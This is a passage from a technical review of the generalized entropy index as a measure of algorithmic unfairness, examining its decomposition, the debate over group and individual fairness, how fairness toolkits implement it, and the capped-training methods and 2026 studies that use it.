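The experiment most relevant to the tradeoff used a training method by Muhammad Bilal Zafar, a co-author of the paper, and other colleagues. The method limits how strongly group membership can be related to the distance of a classifier's mistakes from its decision boundary. Speicher and colleagues applied it to false negatives among White and non-White defendants. They trained a series of logistic regressions, lowering a multiplier from 1 (no constraint) to 0 (the tightest constraint) in steps of 0.05.

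As the constraint tightened, the between-group component fell and inequality among White defendants rose almost steadily. Between multipliers of 0.8 and 0.6, overall unfairness also rose, and at some settings it was higher than without any constraint. Unlike Proposition 3.3, this experiment compares the constrained classifiers with an ordinary one. But it covers only one training method and one data set with two groups, and overall unfairness rose over only part of the range.

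Changes in how many people a classifier accepts can also affect such a comparison. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, found that methods for reducing bias can greatly change this number. On the Adult dataset, one method accepted 0.5% of people and another 39.3%, though 23.9% had the positive label. Since the entropy score generally rises with rejections, a constraint could raise it just by making the classifier stricter. If we hold the acceptance rate fixed, the mean benefit is fixed too, and the total depends only on the number of errors, so a rise in overall unfairness would just reflect the familiar loss of accuracy.

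Goethals and colleagues also show that these methods reorder people within each group, so that someone can lose a place to another member of the same group. They argue that reordering makes sense only if the original ranking within the group was biased. Otherwise, a designer can keep the ranking and set a different threshold for each group.

Newer tests found effects in the same direction as the COMPAS experiment, but mostly small ones. Dentcheva and Tian compared several training methods with a plain support vector machine over 100 runs, on Adult and on a public health insurance data set. Every method that imposed a group constraint increased the within-group component. On the insurance data, the increases were below half a percent. The largest increase on Adult, from a constraint on equalized odds between men and women, works out to about 8%.

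Their own method, which penalizes differences in risk between groups instead of imposing a fixed constraint, lowered the within-group component by 3% to 11% and made true positive rates more equal. Kim, Yu and Kim (2023), in *Within-group fairness*, also report training methods that improve fairness within groups, by their own definitions, without reducing accuracy or fairness between groups. So the increase seems common with group constraints, but it isn't inevitable.

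### A small share can be a large gap

Speicher and colleagues warn that existing methods may be addressing only a small fraction of overall unfairness. This is arithmetically right, but a small between-group share does not mean that the gap between groups is small. Suppose a classifier accepts 60% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size, and acceptance counts as a benefit of 1. Most people would call this gap of 20 percentage points serious, yet the between-group component is 0.02 and the overall index is 0.5, so the between-group share is only 4%.

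The between-group share is low because it depends on the square of the gap in acceptance rates. With two equal groups and half of all people accepted, a gap of 10 percentage points gives a share of 1%, and a gap of 50 points gives only 25%. The rest is within-group unfairness, which arises because a yes-or-no decision accepts some members of each group and rejects others.

Economists have the same problem with incomes. In *Re-Interpreting Sub-Group Inequality Decompositions*, Elbers, Lanjouw and colleagues propose comparing the between-group component with its highest possible value given the number and relative sizes of the groups. This helps when one group is a small minority. If a classifier accepts 32% of a minority that makes up a tenth of the population and 52% of everyone else, the between-group component is 1.4% of the total but 13% of its maximum. In the example with equal groups,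 the maximum is the whole total, so the share stays at 4%.

The gap between the group means is therefore the better measure of how differently a classifier treats two groups. The between-group share measures what fraction of the inequality would disappear if the group means became equal and nothing else changed.

### Do group and individual fairness conflict?

Speicher and colleagues see a tension between different kinds of fairness in their results. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that individual and group fairness don't conflict in principle. People usually defend individual fairness on grounds of consistency, the idea that like cases should be treated alike, and group fairness on grounds of egalitarianism, for example the view that nobody should be worse off through bad luck. But consistency can't be applied until someone decides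 which features make two cases alike, and that decision can take bad luck into account.

Binns's main example is college admissions. Suppose a panel believes that adversity lowers the scores of applicants from group A by an average of 100 points on the SAT, a US admissions test. It can require equal acceptance rates, which is a group measure, or treat a score of 1500 from group A as similar to 1600 from group B, which is an individual measure. If the panel instead believes that the gap comes from personal choices, it can compare raw scores, which is an individual measure, or require calibration, which is a group measure.

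The familiar conflict is between raw scores and equal acceptance rates, which rest on opposite beliefs about what caused the gap between groups. Adjusted scores and calibration also conflict, but with the two beliefs switched between the individual and group measures. Binns adds that two group measures can conflict in the same way, as equal false positive rates and calibration did in the COMPAS debate.

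Many researchers still describe the conflict as mathematical. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, point out that if a model's predictions differ by group, any later adjustment to remove the difference has to use group membership. Two people from different groups with the same features can then get different results. Binns could accept this and reply that the argument depends on treating the raw features as the right basis for comparing people.

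Whether group and individual fairness are compatible also depends on how individual fairness is defined. In *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, Xu and Strohmer (2024) show that the most accurate adjustment for achieving equal treatment of groups violates individual fairness if differences in outcome must stay in proportion to differences between people. In some cases, the adjustment does satisfy a looser definition, which only caps the difference in outcome between similar people.

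None of these results uses the entropy measure. The two components of its decomposition both measure departures from equal benefit, so they don't conflict in principle, and minimizing the total accounts for both. The tradeoff in the COMPAS experiment is practical, because an imperfect classifier may become worse overall when its designer corrects a single average.

Binns's argument applies more directly to the true labels, because the measure treats the differences between groups in those labels as accurate. In the ten-person example, the recorded shares of deserving people are 50%, 25% and 75%. Suppose a panel decides that unequal treatment produced those differences and that half of each group is really deserving. The first classifier, which accepts half of each group, then has a between-group component of 0, and the second has 0.025. With the recorded labels, the same predictions gave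 the reverse, 0.025 for the first classifier and 0 for the second.

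## How toolkits, training methods and later studies use the measure

Fairness toolkits from IBM, LinkedIn and Amazon include the generalized entropy index. IBM's and Amazon's use the original paper's benefit values of 0, 1 and 2, with α = 2 as the standard setting. LinkedIn's lets the user build the benefits from other statistics, so the same index name can refer to quite different scores.

### What the toolkits calculate

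AIF360 is an open-source Python library of fairness measures that IBM started. One of its functions takes the true labels and the predictions and returns overall unfairness, using α = 2 by default. Another returns the between-group component, with the same default. Subtracting that component from the overall score gives the within-group component, provided the groups cover everyone and both calculations use the same α.

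The score depends on which label counts as positive. The default is 1, but the published COMPAS data use 1 for people who reoffended. Suppose a classifier predicts that every defendant will reoffend, but 55% of them won't. The correct score is 0.61. With the default setting, the 55% are counted as false positives and the score is 0.05.

The between-group component also depends on the choice of groups. If the user names one privileged group, the function compares it with everyone else combined. For three separate groups of equal size with mean benefits of 1, 1.2 and 0.8, the component is 0.013. If the user names the first group as privileged, the function merges the other two into one group with a mean of 1, and the component is zero.

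The documentation for release 0.2.3 of AIF360 incorrectly defines the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. At α = 2 the index is half the square of this coefficient, so the coefficient is the square root of twice the index. The documentation instead defines it as twice the square root of the index, which is 41% too large. For an index of 0.2, this gives 0.89 instead of 0.63. The description of the main function gives the correct relation. The mistake doesn't change how classifiers rank, but the resulting values can't be compared with those from other software.

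In 2020, LinkedIn released LiFT, a toolkit by Sriram Vasudevan and Krishnaram Kenthapadi for very large data sets. The user chooses a statistic, such as precision (the share of deserving people among those accepted). LiFT builds a list of benefits from it and applies the generalized entropy index, the Atkinson index or another aggregate measure to the list. The user guide gives no default α and doesn't cover splitting the index into components.

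If the list has one precision figure per group, the index compares groups instead of people, and each group counts once whatever its size. Two groups with precision of 0.9 and 0.6 then score 0.02. If the first group contains 90% of the people and the index weights the groups by size, the score is 0.005. LinkedIn also includes a test of whether a performance difference between groups is larger than chance would produce, which we can't determine from the index alone.

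Amazon SageMaker Clarify, the auditing tool from Amazon Web Services, sets α to 2. Its documentation describes overall unfairness but not the split into between-group and within-group parts. The documentation also gives the index a range of 0 to 0.5, which is wrong, as the COMPAS scores already showed. If a share p of people deserve the good label, rejecting everyone gives a score of p/(2(1 − p)), which exceeds 0.5 when more than half are deserving. The true maximum for n people is (n − 1)/2, so a score of 0.25 isn't halfway to the worst case. Amazon has closed Clarify to new customers and plans no new features, but existing customers can keep using it.

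Availability in a toolkit is weak evidence that anyone relies on the score. The documentation for these three toolkits explains how to compute it but describes no audit or decision that depended on the result.

### Training under a cap on unfairness

Speicher and colleagues use the index to measure the unfairness of finished classifiers, while Jin and colleagues make it part of training. In the February 2023 version of their paper, Jin and colleagues look for the classifier with the fewest errors among those whose index does not exceed a cap. They set the benefits to c − a, c and c + a instead of 0, 1 and 2. They require c to be larger than a, so even a false negative has a positive benefit and the index is finite at α = 0.

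The search covers mixtures of classifiers. A mixture picks one of its classifiers at random, and its error and index are the averages over the classifiers in it. This makes the problem convex and so easier to solve. It also lets a mixture meet a cap of 0.06 on the index by choosing with equal probability between a classifier with an index of 0.02 and one with an index of 0.10.

Jin and colleagues solve the problem as a repeated game between a learner and an adversary who sets the penalty for unfairness. Each round has three steps:

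1. The adversary draws a penalty, either zero or a fixed maximum, with probabilities that depend on earlier rounds.
2. The learner picks the classifier with the lowest value of error + penalty × (index − cap).
3. If that classifier exceeds the cap, the adversary becomes more likely to draw the maximum. If it scores below the cap, zero becomes more likely.

The result is a mixture that gives equal weight to the learner's choice in every round.

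Contrary to their theorem, the mixture produced by the procedure as printed does not always come close to the lowest error possible under the cap. The penalty is always zero or the maximum, so the learner solves only two different problems and, ties aside, picks only two classifiers. The cap affects only how often each one appears in the mixture.

Suppose there are three classifiers to choose from, the cap is 0.05 and the maximum penalty is 20:

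| Classifier | Error | Index | Error + 20 × index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 0.10 | 2.15 |
| B | 16% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| C | 30% | 0.03 | 0.90 |

The learner picks A when the penalty is zero and C when it is 20. The mixture settles at an average index of 0.05, with an error of about 26%. Classifier B meets the cap on its own with an error of only 16%, but the learner never picks it. The usual form of the game avoids this because the learner responds to the average penalty instead of the one the adversary drew.

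The theorem's guarantee about the cap is also loose, since it allows the mixture's index to exceed the cap by up to 0.05 with the settings used in the experiments. For comparison, a classifier with 12% false negatives and 5% false positives has an index of only 0.035 at α = 2 and c/a = 1.6, one of the ratios in the experiments.

### How large a sample the index needs

A classifier that meets the cap on its training data may not meet it on new people. Jin and colleagues therefore bound the difference between the index in a sample and the index in the population it was drawn from. The bound shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. The bound is smaller for low α and high c/a, so they recommend both.

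With c/a = 2, their formula requires about 210,000 people at α = 0, and about 12.6 million at α = 2, to be 95% sure that the two values differ by no more than 0.01. The actual difference will usually be much smaller than the bound. For the original benefits of 0, 1 and 2, where c/a = 1, the formula gives no finite bound.

These figures apply only to a classifier chosen before anyone looked at the sample, because the formula doesn't account for how many classifiers the learner could choose from. Jin and colleagues give another bound that accounts for this and is tighter when the classifier makes few errors.

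Both parts of their advice have drawbacks. Raising c/a shrinks the index as well as the bound. For the classifier with 12% false negatives and 5% false positives, the bound at α = 2 shrinks faster than the index only until c/a reaches about 4.5, after which it grows relative to the index. In the experiments, accuracy was more sensitive to the cap when α was low. At α = 0 and c/a = 1.6, a strict cap led to relatively high error.

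### What the cap did in experiments

Jin and colleagues used four data sets: Adult, COMPAS, Law School (whether a student passes the bar exam) and a Dutch census (whether a person has a prestigious job). For each one, they trained a logistic regression on 70% of the data and let the learner choose among 201 cut-offs for the predicted probabilities. Changing the cut-off doesn't change how the model ranks people, so the experiments provide little evidence about what the cap would do if the learner could also change the ranking.

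On the Adult and COMPAS data sets, tighter caps reduced unfairness on the test data and raised the error. As the cap tightened, the between-group component rose on Adult, where the groups were men and women, but fell on COMPAS, where they were White and African-American defendants. The gaps in false negative and false positive rates rose and fell with the component. In all four data sets, the between-group component was very small compared with the overall index.

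Jin and colleagues conclude that controlling the index has no specific effect on these group measures, but they do not establish when the between-group component moves with the total. That may partly depend on how the groups' mean benefits change. At the values of α they tested, false negatives add more to the index than false positives, so a tighter cap on the index tends to favor accepting more people, which raises a group's mean benefit. The between-group component tends to grow if the extra acceptances go mainly to the group that already has the higher mean, and it shrinks if they go mainly to the other group, at least until that group overtakes the first. A designer who wants to limit the between-group component would have to cap it separately.

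### Two studies from 2026

Later studies have used the index to compare training methods, with different definitions of benefit and mixed success. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, link people in a network and spread their predicted scores along the links, so that connected people end up with more similar scores. Some networks link people with similar features, some link everyone through their demographic group, and some do both.

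They set α to 2 but give every correct prediction a benefit of 1 and every error a benefit of 0. The mean benefit then equals the accuracy, A, and the index simplifies to (1 − A)/(2A), which is 0.125 at 80% accuracy and 0.167 at 75%. The index therefore contains no information beyond accuracy, and a less accurate classifier always scores as more unfair.

The published results show the opposite. These are the average changes from a plain logistic regression on Adult, COMPAS and a German credit data set:

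| Network | Accuracy (percentage points) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | −1.7 | −0.178 |
| Nearest neighbors and groups | −1.6 | −0.171 |
| Everyone within a set distance | −1.4 | −0.151 |
| Set distance and groups | −0.1 | −0.009 |
| Groups only | −2.7 | −0.278 |

The index fell by 0.09 to 0.11 for each percentage point of accuracy lost, so it seems to follow accuracy but in the wrong direction. A sign error may be the cause. The paper's general formula has α(1 − α) in the denominator instead of the standard α(α − 1), which makes the index negative at α = 2. The same error in the program would explain the direction of the change but not its size, since a drop in accuracy from 80% to 77.3% should change the index by only 0.02. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues attribute the improvement to the networks' smoothing effect. Until someone explains the discrepancy, these figures are not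 good evidence that the networks reduce unfairness on this measure.

Dentcheva and Tian keep the original definition of benefits in their August 2026 comparison of training methods. Their method reduced the within-group component most on the public health insurance data. For that data, they trained on 20,000 Californians at a time and tested in eight states. With groups defined by sex, the component was 0.145 for a plain support vector machine and 0.129 for their method. The figures for race were almost the same.

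They also tested their method on Adult with the wrong sex or race in 20% of the training records. It still lowered the within-group component, by 3.2% for sex and 5.6% for race, compared with 2.6% and 5.4% with correct records. So the improvement on this data set doesn't seem to depend on accurate group records.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. When Dentcheva and Tian pooled the states in the insurance data, F1, a common measure of classification quality, was almost the same for their method (0.668) and the support vector machine (0.670). Their method may accept more people, which can lower the overall score without reducing the number of errors. A classifier with 20% false negatives and 8% false positives scores 0.17, while one with 14% of each scores 0.14, although both misclassify 28% of people. Separate counts of false negatives and false positives would help to settle this.

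Dentcheva and Tian leave out the between-group component on the grounds that it repeats their true positive rates, but the ten-person example showed that it can be zero when these rates differ. It can also be above zero when the rates are equal. Suppose two groups are the same size, half of each deserves the good label, and the true positive rate is 80% in both. If the classifier accepts 10% of the undeserving people in one group and 30% in the other, the mean benefits are 0.95 and 1.05, so the component is above zero.

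In the insurance data, the true share of people with public coverage is nearly the same in all ten groups defined by sex and race, ranging from 36.0% to 39.4% in California, so the between-group component mostly reflects differences in acceptance rates. Including it would have added information to the true positive rates that Dentcheva and Tian report.

Both studies use α = 2 and cite the same 2018 paper, but their scores are not directly comparable because they define benefits differently. A classifier with 10% false positives and 10% false negatives scores 0.1 under Dentcheva and Tian's definition and 0.125 under that of Pérez-Peralta and colleagues.
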